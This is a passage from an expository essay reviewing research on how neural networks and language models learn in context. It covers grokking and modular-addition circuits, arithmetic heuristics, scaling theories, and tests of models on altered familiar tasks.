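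Networks with more layers did better than ordinary gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them by adding an operation to gradient descent that repeatedly transforms the inputs so that it converges faster. They also trained a two-layer network on prompts where each input and its output were separate tokens, and it performed as well as one step of gradient descent, not two. Apparently, the first layer copied each output next to its input, much as an earlier attention head copies information for an induction head to use, and the second layer learned from the resulting pairs.

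*What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) reached similar conclusions at about the same time. It gives a more complicated construction, in which several layers carry out one step, and also covers ridge regression, a standard line-fitting method that favours small weights. Trained transformers performed as well as such methods. But von Oswald and colleagues note that equal performance doesn't show that the trained weights match the construction, which is why their own comparison of weights is important.

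### A warning about equivalence

Some claims that prompts "update" a model are true for a trivial reason. In *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025), the researchers prove that the effect of any prompt on a transformer block is the same as that of a small change to the block's weights. Let **a** be the output of the attention layer without the examples in the prompt, and let **d** be the difference that the examples make. The next layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. Then

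W(**a** + **d**) = (W + W**d** **a**ᵀ / |**a**|²) **a**

because **a**ᵀ**a** equals |**a**|². The left side is what the model really computes. The right side is what it would compute if someone removed the examples and adjusted the weights instead.

This equivalence might allow engineers to replace a long prompt with a small change to the weights. But Dherin and colleagues point out that it holds for any prompt and any weights, including random weights before training. They also rewrite the effect of reading successive tokens as a series of gradient steps, again for any weights. A random network doesn't learn anything useful from its prompt, so an equivalence that holds for random networks can't be evidence of a learning procedure. The evidence has to show that training produced particular weights that reduce the error on the task, as von Oswald's experiment did.

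### When learning wins over memorisation

Von Oswald's networks saw a new function in every prompt, so they had little to memorise. *Pretraining Task Diversity and the Emergence of Non-Bayesian In-Context Learning for Regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) instead used a fixed list of functions and varied its length, keeping the total number of training prompts the same. With up to about 64 functions, the transformer used the examples to identify which function on the list they came from, then applied what it had memorised about that function. It did this about as well as possible but couldn't handle new functions. With a long enough list, it learned new functions nearly as well as if it had trained on an unlimited supply. For the smaller models, the change came at about 2^11.5 (2,900) functions.

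Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found out what happens inside the network. They used Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. For example, in one town, the day after a sunny day might have a 70% chance of being sunny, a 20% chance of being cloudy and a 10% chance of being rainy. Another town has different probabilities. A network that sees a month of weather from an unnamed town can either recognise the town and recall its probabilities, or estimate them from that month alone.

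Their chains had ten states, and they trained two-layer transformers on a fixed set of K chains. Depending on K and the length of training, the networks used one of four strategies:

| Phase | What the network takes from the sequence | How it predicts | Works on new chains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | How often each state occurs | Uses these frequencies directly | Yes, but roughly |
| G2 | Which states follow which | Uses what followed the current state before | Yes, as well as possible |
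| M1 | How often each state occurs | Identifies a stored chain and recalls its probabilities | No |
| M2 | Which states follow which | Identifies a stored chain and recalls its probabilities | No |

Every network started in G1. When trained on fewer than about 94 chains, a threshold the researchers call K1*, it moved to M1 and then gradually to M2. Above K1*, it moved abruptly to G2 and could then predict chains it had never seen. Between K1* and a second threshold, K2*, the network eventually moved to M2 and lost this ability. Its loss on the training chains kept falling while its predictions for new chains got worse. Above K2*, it should stay in G2 however long training lasts.

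The researchers estimated K2* at about 7,000 from how fast the time before the switch increased with the number of chains. They couldn't observe it directly, since a network that hasn't switched yet might still do so later. A second method, based on the share of chains that the networks memorised, gave about 5,000.

Gibson and colleagues found the circuits by interrupting one connection at a time and measuring how much the predictions changed. In G2 they found an induction head that averages what followed every earlier occurrence of the current state, rather than copying what followed a single one. In the weather example, it would look up every sunny day in the month and count what came next.

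M2 uses a different circuit. The early part of the network encodes each pair of neighbouring states, and the second attention layer averages these codes over the whole sequence to produce a task vector, a list of numbers that identifies the chain. The last part of the network combines this vector with the current state to retrieve the stored probabilities. When the researchers inserted the task vector from one chain's sequence while the network was reading a sequence from another, the network predicted according to the first chain.

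Near K1*, which of the two circuits the network ends up using depends on which forms first. The induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, but memorising takes longer with more chains. Slowing the development of the induction head roughly doubled K1*. Giving the network the identity of the current chain, which made memorisation faster, raised K1* about tenfold. With 94 chains, some networks quickly developed induction heads and others never did, although they differed only in their random starting weights. So a network can fail to learn a general procedure even when the data contains everything it needs to learn it.

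The threshold K2* seems to depend on how much the network can store. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that retrieves the probabilities reduced K2* tenfold. More chains should favour the induction head because each chain has 100 probabilities, so a network that memorises 7,000 chains has to store some 700,000, while the instructions for counting are the same length for any number of chains.

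### Why one strategy prevails

A general procedure is a worse choice for the training tasks themselves, since a network that recognises the chain needs a shorter sequence to predict well. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain why networks nevertheless learn to generalise, and why they sometimes stop. Their formula compares the two strategies:

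log-odds of memorising = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (C_M^β − C_G^β)

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising strategy's loss is on the training tasks. C_M and C_G are the Kolmogorov complexities of the memorising and generalising strategies. The researchers estimated these by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs and measuring the size of the compressed files. They fitted α, β and γ to the behaviour of real networks.

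Early in training N is small, so the last term dominates and the simpler strategy is favoured. The advantage of memorising grows with each step and may eventually outweigh its extra complexity. Adding more tasks makes the list longer, which postpones the switch to memorising. With enough tasks, the two strategies may also make almost the same predictions, so that ΔL is close to zero and the switch never happens.

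Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear functions, a classification task, and a game in which the network had to estimate the mix of coloured balls in an urn. In all three, the formula's estimate of how far a network had moved towards memorising correlated at 0.98 or higher with the network's actual behaviour. That is impressive for a formula with three adjustable numbers. But it compares only two strategies, which the researchers specified in advance, and the size of a compressed file may be a poor guide to how hard something is for a transformer to learn.

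Gwern's argument depends on training penalising bulky solutions, and the networks in these experiments behaved as if it did. The penalty was weaker in networks with wider layers, which memorised more. This gives some support, at least in small experiments, to Karpathy's complaint that big models memorise too much.

Raventós and colleagues reported that when the list of tasks is long enough to pass the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to the general solution, but Wurgaft and colleagues found that even with very long lists it still drifts very slowly towards memorising. They also disagree about whether the general solution is Bayesian, meaning that the network weighs possible explanations by how likely they were beforehand and how well they fit the examples. Raventós and colleagues call it non-Bayesian because the best Bayesian predictor for the training prompts would consider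 only functions on the list. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it is Bayesian if the network starts by considering all functions of the same kind as those on the list, and that a preference for simplicity can justify doing so. This second disagreement seems to be mostly about the word "Bayesian", as both sides agree about what the network does.

We can't apply these thresholds directly to language models. The internet contains far more than 7,000 tasks, but a large model can also store far more than a two-layer network. Some tasks also appear on the internet much more often than others, whereas each experiment used its tasks about equally often. A large model might well memorise the common tasks and need a learning procedure only for the rare ones.

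### Extracting a learning procedure on purpose

If prediction can extract a learning procedure from data, engineers should be able to design data for that purpose. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) did this by training a transformer on recordings of reinforcement learning programs practising many tasks, from their first attempts to their best. The transformer learned to predict the next action from everything that had happened so far. Since the recorded actions got better over time, the transformer could predict them well only by getting better too. On new tasks of the same kind, it improved from one attempt to the next with fixed weights, and it needed less experience than the programs it had imitated.

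This is the clearest case of an algorithm hidden in training data, because we know an algorithm produced the data. Byrnes claims that imitation can't give a model the ability to keep learning. Imitation did give the transformer an ability to learn, but only on tasks short enough to fit in its prompt. Byrnes was talking about learning that continues indefinitely, so the result narrows his claim without refuting it. Human writing is also a much poorer record of learning than this data. A textbook or a published proof is more like an expert's final attempt, and people rarely write down their earlier attempts.

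*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, Nature, 2025) describes TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables. For example, given a table of patients with their test results and diagnoses, plus a new patient with no diagnosis, it reads the whole table as a prompt and predicts the missing diagnosis without further training. It learned from millions of artificial tables. A program that did no learning itself generated them from random relationships between columns. On real tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN was more accurate than the best earlier methods. For classification, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest alternatives did after four hours of tuning.

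TabPFN shows that a practical learning procedure can come from data that contains no human reasoning. But its designers had to decide which kinds of relationship were likely in real data when they wrote the program that generated its training tables, and the resulting procedure works only for tables. This fits the no-free-lunch theorems, since TabPFN is good at the kinds of problem its artificial data prepared it for. We can't infer from this whether ordinary text would produce an equally good procedure for a much wider range of tasks.

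In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Nature, 2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a computer discover the rule by which other networks learn. They ran a large population of agents in many environments. One network determined how the agents updated themselves, and the researchers adjusted that network so that the agents learned better. The resulting rule outperformed all existing ones on a standard set of Atari games, and several of the best human-designed methods on tests that were not used to discover it.

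The rule changes the agents' weights, so it isn't in-context learning. It is closer to the kind of learner Sutton wants, except that nobody designed the details. The core view and the learner view are less opposed than they seem, because a good learning algorithm could belong to the learner and still come from data. In this case, though, the data were experience rather than text.

### Whether large language models do the same

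The obvious objection to most of this evidence is that researchers trained the networks only on examples of learning problems, so it would be surprising if the networks didn't learn to solve them. Large language models, by contrast, train mostly on text about other things. *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) cites two 2024 studies that found only weak similarities between gradient descent and how real language models use examples. The studies also found that the hand-built weights in the theory differ from those in actual models.

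Narnoli and Surdeanu made their own comparison with GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B, three fairly small models that are now well behind the best ones. They gave each model labelled texts and asked it to label another. They gave the same examples to logistic regression, a simple method based on gradient descent, and to a nearest-neighbour method, which gives a text the most common label among the most similar examples. When the examples were closely relevant to the new text, the language models mostly gave the same answers as these simple methods. For example, with ten examples, the three models and both simple methods were all 88% or 89% accurate at sorting news stories by subject. Overall, the models' answers agreed slightly more with the nearest-neighbour method than with logistic regression.

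This counts against the idea that language models run plain gradient descent, but not against the idea that they run a learning procedure, since looking for similar examples is also a learning procedure, and a short one. The two methods may also be more alike than they sound. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, trained one-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention to classify points. The transformers appeared to carry out a version of gradient descent in which examples similar to the new point have much more influence. In softmax attention, if one example's score is 2 higher than another's, its label gets e² (about 7.4) times as much weight. A similarity-weighted vote among neighbours would do much the same thing. But the experiment used artificial data and a tiny network, so it addresses only part of the objection.

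A more serious problem is that some of what looks like learning from examples is only recognition. In Narnoli and Surdeanu's test on film reviews, GPT-4o-mini could already tell positive reviews from negative ones, and its accuracy was 92% with either one example or 30. Rød and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing the correct labels in the prompt with random ones often reduced accuracy only modestly. Accuracy should have fallen much further if the model had learned from the labels. Such recognition fits Chollet's picture of a prompt selecting a stored program, and it resembles Gibson's memorising circuit, where the examples only identify which stored chain to use.

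But other tasks show larger gains. On a test of recognising offensive posts, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 58% with one example to 74% with 30. This doesn't prove that the model learned the task, since more examples can also help it work out which familiar definition of "offensive" applies. The best evidence of learning comes from tasks the model can't already know, such as translating a language that Gemini 1.5 learned from a grammar book. Large models, like small ones, probably both learn new tasks and recognise familiar ones, and the balance may depend on how familiar the task is.

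Critics also point out that in-context learning is sensitive to things that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the examples. Old examples can also interfere with new ones. Rød and colleagues trained small transformers on linear functions and on quadratic functions, but never on both in the same prompt. They then tested the models on prompts that switched from linear to quadratic examples. The more linear examples came before the switch, the worse the predictions were afterwards. Further quadratic examples helped, but each one helped less than the one before. They also mention a test of Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter chatbot, which answered every question correctly when the prompt contained one short story but only about 75% when it contained eight.

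The result with switched functions is weaker evidence against a learning procedure than it looks. Ordinary statistical software would have the same problem if it were given data from two functions and told to fit one. The small transformers had never seen a prompt in which the function changed, so they had not been trained to discard the early examples. Still, a person would probably notice the change soon, and a procedure that depends this much on the form of its training prompts is less general than the one the core view describes. Order effects are harder to reconcile with a learning procedure, because the order of the examples usually carries no information about the task.

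Adrian de Wynter's *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025) examines this sensitivity on a large scale. He argues that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but that only experiments can show how well it works. His tests tried to separate it from memorisation and from the effects of wording. With many examples in the prompt, accuracy depended little on the model or the prompt's style. But it dropped when the test questions differed systematically from the examples, especially when the model wrote out its reasoning. Accuracy also varied a lot between formally similar tasks. He concludes that models pick up regularities in the prompt and have limited ability to generalise to new tasks.

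De Wynter's results fit better with a model that has learned several ways of learning, each of which works only on some kinds of pattern, than with one that has learned a single general procedure. If a model used the same procedure for all these tasks, its accuracy should be similar on problems of the same form, provided it has the knowledge it needs. A defender of the core view can reply that later models may do better, and that people also find some versions of a logic problem much harder than others. People do better, for instance, when a rule is about who may drink alcohol than when the same rule is about letters and numbers, but this difference doesn't support the claim that there is one general procedure.

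## Whether trained models hold one general procedure or many special ones

Tests can fail to distinguish a set of heuristics from an algorithm, so some researchers examine the computations inside the network. They work out what part of the network seems to compute, then disable or replace that part and check whether the output changes as expected. They have done this most thoroughly for arithmetic, where it is fairly clear what an algorithm would look like.

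### Memorising first and generalising later

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of a table, such as an addition table, and tested them on the rest. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 4 comes after 3. One network, trained on half the table for division modulo 97, got nearly all of those entries right within 1,000 training steps but hardly generalised to the other half until about step 100,000. By around a million steps, it got nearly all of the other half right too. The researchers called this late improvement grokking.

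For some tables, the networks only memorised the entries they were trained on. This happened with the rule x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when they were trained on 95% of the table. One line of Python would print that table too, but training didn't find the rule within the 100,000 steps allowed.

Grokking doesn't prove that a network has found an algorithm, so someone has to examine the network's internals to know what it has learned. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found the same delay in simpler methods, including linear regression. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced it with images and text, and eliminated it in tasks like Power's.

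### How a network adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 entries in the addition table. They recovered the model's method, which treats addition as rotation around a circle.

Imagine a dial with 113 marks around the edge. The network puts each number *n* at mark 14*n*, going round as often as necessary. To add 60 and 70, it does the following:

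1. It finds both numbers on the dial. 14 × 60 is 840, which is seven full turns and 49 marks. 14 × 70 is 980, or eight turns and 76 marks. The network stores each position as a sine and a cosine.
2. It adds the two rotations. 49 + 76 is 125, or one full turn and 12 marks.
3. It compares the result with every possible answer. 14 × 17 is 238, two turns and 12 marks, so 17 is in exactly the right place.
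4. It repeats this on four more dials, which use 35, 41, 42 and 52 in place of 14, and adds up the scores.

The usual instruction to subtract 113 from large totals is unnecessary, since a full turn returns to the start. For the second step the network needs two identities from school trigonometry. If *a* and *b* are the two numbers and *w* is 2π × 14/113, then

cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

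sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

The score of a possible answer *c* is cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is 1 if *c* is correct and less than 1 otherwise.

One dial isn't enough because the wrong answers 9 and 25 are one mark away from 17 and score above 0.998. But on the dial that uses 35, they are almost opposite 17 and score −0.99. If all five dials count equally, 17 gets a total of 5, while 9 and 25 each get about 1.4.

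Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the predictions worse, but removing everything except the five improved them, reducing the loss by 70%. This is very strong evidence for the account, because if it were wrong, removing everything else would almost certainly have made the predictions worse.

The network therefore has a general procedure for the whole table, but the network itself isn't compact. At two bytes each, its roughly 200,000 parameters take up about 40 times as much space as the full table. We can't infer much about the length of the procedure inside a model from the model's size.

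The researchers could also measure how much of the circuit existed at each stage of training. The network memorised answers for the first 1,400 passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 it built the rotation circuit, although it still did badly on new sums. Its accuracy on them then jumped as it lost the memorised answers. Weight decay, an optional setting that shrinks the weights slightly at each step, drove this change, because the circuit works with smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or something similar, these networks never generalised. Power and colleagues didn't use weight decay in their million-step run, but they found that random noise during training can also help networks generalise.

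This is the pressure towards compact solutions that Gwern's argument requires, although small weights aren't quite the same thing as a short program.

Even for this one table, different networks can learn different circuits. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings was enough to produce a different circuit, but argues that all these circuits are versions of the same abstract algorithm. Whether two networks use "the same procedure" can therefore depend on how detailed the description of the procedure is.

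### Rules of thumb in language models

A language model sees sums scattered among text about everything else, so it may be less likely to learn a general rule for them than a network trained only on one table is to learn the rule for that table. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four language models with 6 to 70 billion parameters complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =".

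In these models, a few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator together, and the layers between the attention layers compute the answer. Each neuron in those layers responds to some pattern in its input and makes certain outputs more likely. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers accounted for most of the model's arithmetic. Most of these neurons followed a simple rule. One responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and made every number in that range more likely. Others responded, for example, when the first number was even. No one rule identifies an answer such as 158, but more of the rules raise the likelihood of 158 than of any other number. The researchers call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

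"Arithmetic Without Algorithms" checked this by disabling the neurons whose rules applied to a particular problem. Accuracy fell much further than when the same number of other arithmetic neurons were disabled. The paper also followed one model, Pythia-6.9B, through training and found that the rules accumulated gradually from early on. Unlike in Nanda's network, no algorithm later took over.

This is some of the most direct evidence for the many-patterns view. But a set of simple rules can also amount to an algorithm. If one rule limits the result to between 150 and 159 and another requires it to end in 8, only 158 fits. A set of such rules covering every range and every last digit would give the right answer to every problem up to some limit. Whether a model's rules amount to an algorithm therefore depends on how systematic they are. Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of rule themselves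 after looking at the neurons, and they acknowledge that a network may organise things in ways that people don't notice.

### One circuit for sums and calendars

Later work suggests that the rules for addition are quite systematic. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that language models add by much the same rotation method as Nanda's network. They studied three models, two of which Nikankin also used. According to a summary by the physics and AI institute IAIFI, they tested every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found that the models store each number as a kind of spiral, which combines positions on several circles.

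Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) that Llama 3.1 8B also uses its addition circuit for calendar questions. Asked which month is six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. This was unexpected because the model also stores the months in a circle of twelve, where six steps from August would lead straight to February. It doesn't seem to use that circle for the calculation.

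Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post by the company where much of this team works, explains how the circuit adds. The model represents a number by its remainders. For 17, these are 1 after division by 2, 2 after division by 5, 7 after division by 10, and 17 after division by 100. To add 6 and 8, the circuit adds each kind of remainder separately:

| Divide by | Remainder of 6 | Remainder of 8 | Remainder of the sum |
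|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

The larger circles show roughly how big the answer is, and the smaller ones separate it from its neighbours. Together they give 14.

The best evidence is a kind of transplant. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February". When they copied it from the August question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. Transplants from questions about months produced the expected number over 60% of the time and never produced a month. (This counts cases where the answer was exactly 100 too high, such as 114.)

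Most of one layer's contribution to addition comes from only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer. Disabling them reduced the model's accuracy at addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in the layer instead left it at 86%. To answer the questions about months, weekdays and hours, the model mostly used subsets of the same 28.

Nikankin's neurons and Feucht's may partly be the same thing described differently. Two of the 28, for example, distinguish odd sums from even ones. Each looks like a rule of thumb on its own, but both are parts of a regular method, and disabling them shifts the model's answers towards neighbouring ones. The heuristics for addition are therefore probably related. We can't say the same about subtraction, multiplication and division, which Nikankin also studied. Nikankin and his colleagues knew of an earlier report of circular patterns in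 addition and thought the patterns were only part of a more complicated mechanism.

The account of the circuit is also incomplete. When Feucht and colleagues adjusted the circles directly, they had to make the signal ten times stronger than normal to change the model's answer, which suggests that later layers also use other information. They studied only one fairly small model from 2024, and only on questions that involve adding. Unlike column addition, the circuit works only over a limited range, so it is best described as an algorithm for small sums.

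### Memorised errors that rely on reasoning

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found another kind of sharing, between memorisation and general methods. They trained a small transformer on 40,000 four-digit sums after replacing 5% of the answers with wrong ones. The model could reproduce those wrong answers only by memorising them.

The model ignored the errors at first. By step 4,000 it gave the true first digit for nearly all the corrupted sums, although it had never seen their true answers. It later memorised the false answers, but still computed something close to the true ones before producing them. Halfway through the network, the researchers could read off the true first digit in about half of the corrupted cases and the false one in only about a tenth, and the false answer became dominant in the last layer.

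In a second task, a transformer learned facts about invented people and answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To work out the answer, it first has to identify Adam's mentor, Drew. When the researchers removed the information about Drew from the network's activity, the network also became worse at recalling wrong answers it had memorised, even though recalling them doesn't require identifying Drew.

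So these models built memorised exceptions on top of a general method, much like the description of the addition table as a rule plus a list of errors. This supports the core view, because it suggests the general method doesn't need the exceptions. But the two share many connections, so Du and colleagues warn that trying to reduce memorisation could damage reasoning. These networks were also tiny and memorised artificial errors, whereas most facts a language model memorises are true and useful for reasoning.

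### Ability in discrete pieces

Nobody can examine every circuit in a large model in this much detail. Another approach is to ask what models might contain that would explain how they improve with size. Their average loss falls smoothly, following a power law, so each time developers multiply the number of parameters by the same factor, the loss shrinks by a constant factor.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that this smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps. They suppose that ability comes in discrete pieces, which they call quanta. A piece might retrieve a fact or carry out an algorithm, and a network either has it or doesn't. Some pieces are useful much more often than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first. If the share of predictions that need piece number *k* is proportional to

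*k*^−(α+1)

then a network with the first *n* pieces will do badly on all predictions that need a later one. Adding up their shares gives

remaining loss ∝ *n*^−α

Suppose α is 0.5. A network that goes from 1,000 pieces to 100,000 has a hundred times as many, but its remaining loss falls only tenfold, since 100^0.5 is 10. Each later piece is useful too rarely to reduce the loss much. Piece 100,000 is useful 1,000 times less often than piece 1,000, so if every piece takes the same number of examples to learn, the network also needs 1,000 times as much text to learn it.

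The researchers showed that this can happen using an artificial dataset of 500 tasks, some much more common than others. Each task was to determine whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of 1s. Networks learned each task quite suddenly, roughly in order of frequency starting with the most common, while the average loss fell smoothly.

Loss keeps falling smoothly as networks grow over a huge range of sizes. For the Pythia models, excluding the largest one tested, the measured scaling exponent was 0.083, so a hundred times as many parameters reduced the loss by about a third. This fits many special procedures better than a single procedure that does everything. With a single procedure, the loss would drop when a network learned it, and further growth would then bring little benefit.

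But the core view allows for more than a single procedure. A model could learn a general procedure early and then use the rest of its growth to learn facts, which also count as pieces. Induction heads, for example, form abruptly early in training, and the model then improves smoothly for a long time. The overall loss would look the same if the model were accumulating separate skills. A better test would measure how reasoning improves with size when the prompt supplies all the facts.

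It is also uncertain whether language models learn in discrete pieces. Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most predictions use many pieces, but acknowledge that learning may instead be gradual. They also looked for the pieces directly by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameters would change if the model trained on them. Some groups made sense, such as tokens that continue a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result agrees with the theory but is a weak test of it. The analysis was practical only for the smallest model, which has 19 million parameters.

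Other theories produce the same kind of curve. An earlier theory by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan treats a network as approximating a smooth surface, as one can draw a curve with many short straight lines. More lines give a better fit, and the error follows a power law even though the theory involves no discrete skills. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) combines both ideas, with networks learning many pieces gradually and in parallel, and finds that either can dominate, depending on the data. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) keeps the discrete skills but reports that Michaud's model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls during training. So although we would expect smooth scaling if ability consists of many pieces, smooth scaling isn't strong evidence that it does.

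### Turning a network into code

The most convincing way to show that a network contains a short procedure would be to write that procedure out. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a program that tries to do this automatically. It works with recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update an internal state as they go.

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that does a task perfectly, then simplifies its weights. If the states the network passes through fall into neat clusters, MIPS labels them with bits or whole numbers, searches for the shortest formulas that connect them, and writes the result as Python. For example, in a network that adds binary numbers, it found four clusters, one for each combination of the digit to write down and the digit to carry. The resulting program was the standard method of adding with carrying,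 which nobody had given to the network.

MIPS produced a perfect program for 32 of 62 simple tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from that time, solved 30 when the researchers asked it to work out a program from examples. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo couldn't. But MIPS could fail when a task changed slightly. It extracted a program for addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and for running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. Some networks had states that were slightly too noisy to label correctly. Others, such as those that tracked the most common number in a list, used continuous quantities, but MIPS was designed for whole numbers.

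These problems are much worse in large language models. MIPS needs a network that is as small as possible and does one known task without mistakes, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for a vast number of tasks and often makes mistakes. Llama's addition circuit, with its overlapping circles and occasional extra hundred, doesn't have the clean states that MIPS looks for. Transformers also have no single running state, since they can draw on everything earlier in the text. Michaud and colleagues list both transformers and larger networks as future work.

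Even if the method worked on large models, it might recover thousands of short programs. We would still need to know what, if anything, connects them.

### A shared procedure that selects and combines

A network full of specialised circuits could still have a general procedure that uses them. The software that runs Python programs, for example, has separate routines for adding numbers, sorting lists and searching text, but every program depends on a short loop that reads each instruction and calls the right routine. Someone who disabled only the routines, one at a time, would find that each affected only its own tasks, and might wrongly conclude that the software was just a collection of special tricks.

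Disabling a similar part of a language model should affect many unrelated tasks, but so would disabling the input layer. Researchers would also have to show that the part chooses between circuits or passes results between them.

Studies so far have found shared components more often than anything like the loop. Llama uses the same circuit to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Goodfire suggests that networks reuse circuits because they have a limited number of parameters. In Nikankin's study, about 45% of the neurons important to each arithmetic operation were unique to it, and the rest were also important to at least one other operation. These findings support the core view's reply that a model's many procedures would share parts. But a shared adding circuit doesn't show that the model has a general reasoner, because many specialized procedures could use the same circuit.

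When a prompt contains examples, some attention heads carry a compact representation of the task and seem to determine what the rest of the network does. These heads are the best candidates for selecting circuits. This could be a general mechanism, but it would fit Chollet's 2024 account of stored programs equally well.

There is also some evidence that Llama 3.1 8B is bad at combining the circuits it has. It can add 6 and 8, and it can turn 14 into February, which means finding the remainder after division by 12. Yet Feucht and colleagues were surprised to find that it couldn't do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24. Its ability to find remainders seems to be tied to the calendar. On the month questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, it had often computed the correct sum, 30, but failed to convert it into June. A general procedure for combining skills should handle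 both explicit modular arithmetic and these month conversions.

Larger models may do better. These experiments also looked only at answers, or parts of answers, that the model had to produce immediately, so they leave out an important way of combining skills. A reasoning model can write down an intermediate result, such as 14, read it back, and then work out the remainder as a separate step. If the model combines skills in its text this way, the procedure inside the network might only have to choose the next step, and researchers looking for a single circuit that carries out the whole argument would miss that procedure.

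## How models perform on problems unlike their training data

Researchers have traced circuits mostly in small models doing simple tasks, but anyone can test a large model by giving it problems and checking its answers. The core view predicts similar scores on familiar and unfamiliar problems of the same difficulty, while the many-patterns view predicts much lower scores on the unfamiliar ones. It is hard to find problems that are unfamiliar to a model trained on trillions of tokens, so early tests used altered versions of familiar problems.

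### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed a rule in each of 11 tasks that language models could already do to some extent. In the simplest, models had to add two-digit numbers in base 9. Column addition works the same way in base 9 as in ordinary arithmetic, except that a column carries at nine instead of ten. For example, 46 + 37 is 83 in ordinary arithmetic but 84 in base 9, because 6 + 7 makes one nine with four left over.

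GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, got all the ordinary sums right but only 23.4% of the base-9 ones. Reasoning step by step raised the second figure to 38.6%. GPT-4 seemed to understand the instruction, since it was right 90% of the time when they asked it to count up by one in base 9. Other tasks showed similar drops. These are GPT-4's scores with step-by-step reasoning:

| Task | What changed | Usual version | Changed version |
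|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Working out what a Python program does | List positions start at 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting places | 87.8% | 53.6% |

Guessing would get half the chess questions right, so GPT-4 had almost no ability left on the changed version.

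The results for other number bases are also some evidence against the core view, because a general method of column addition should work about equally well in all of them. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 82% of sums right in base 8 and 63% in base 16, both of which programmers use, but only 38% in base 11. Base 11 is closer to ordinary base 10 than either of those, but it is much rarer in text.

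But GPT-4 improved a lot when the prompt contained worked examples. One example raised its accuracy in base 8 from 60% to 97%, and 16 examples raised it in base 9 from 39% to 88%. A model that had only memorised ordinary sums couldn't have done that. GPT-4 either learned from the examples or used them to apply a method it already had. Wu and colleagues also found that models that were better at the usual tasks tended to be better at the changed ones, and concluded that models both reason and recite. People would also be slower and less accurate in base 9, though Wu and colleagues expect them to manage with enough time.

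### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

A smaller change keeps the rules and replaces only the details. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, fell from 87% to 79%, which suggests that it had seen some of the original questions in training. GPT-4o fell only from 95.0% to 94.9%. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the differences aren't statistically significant under a test that other researchers consider more suitable.

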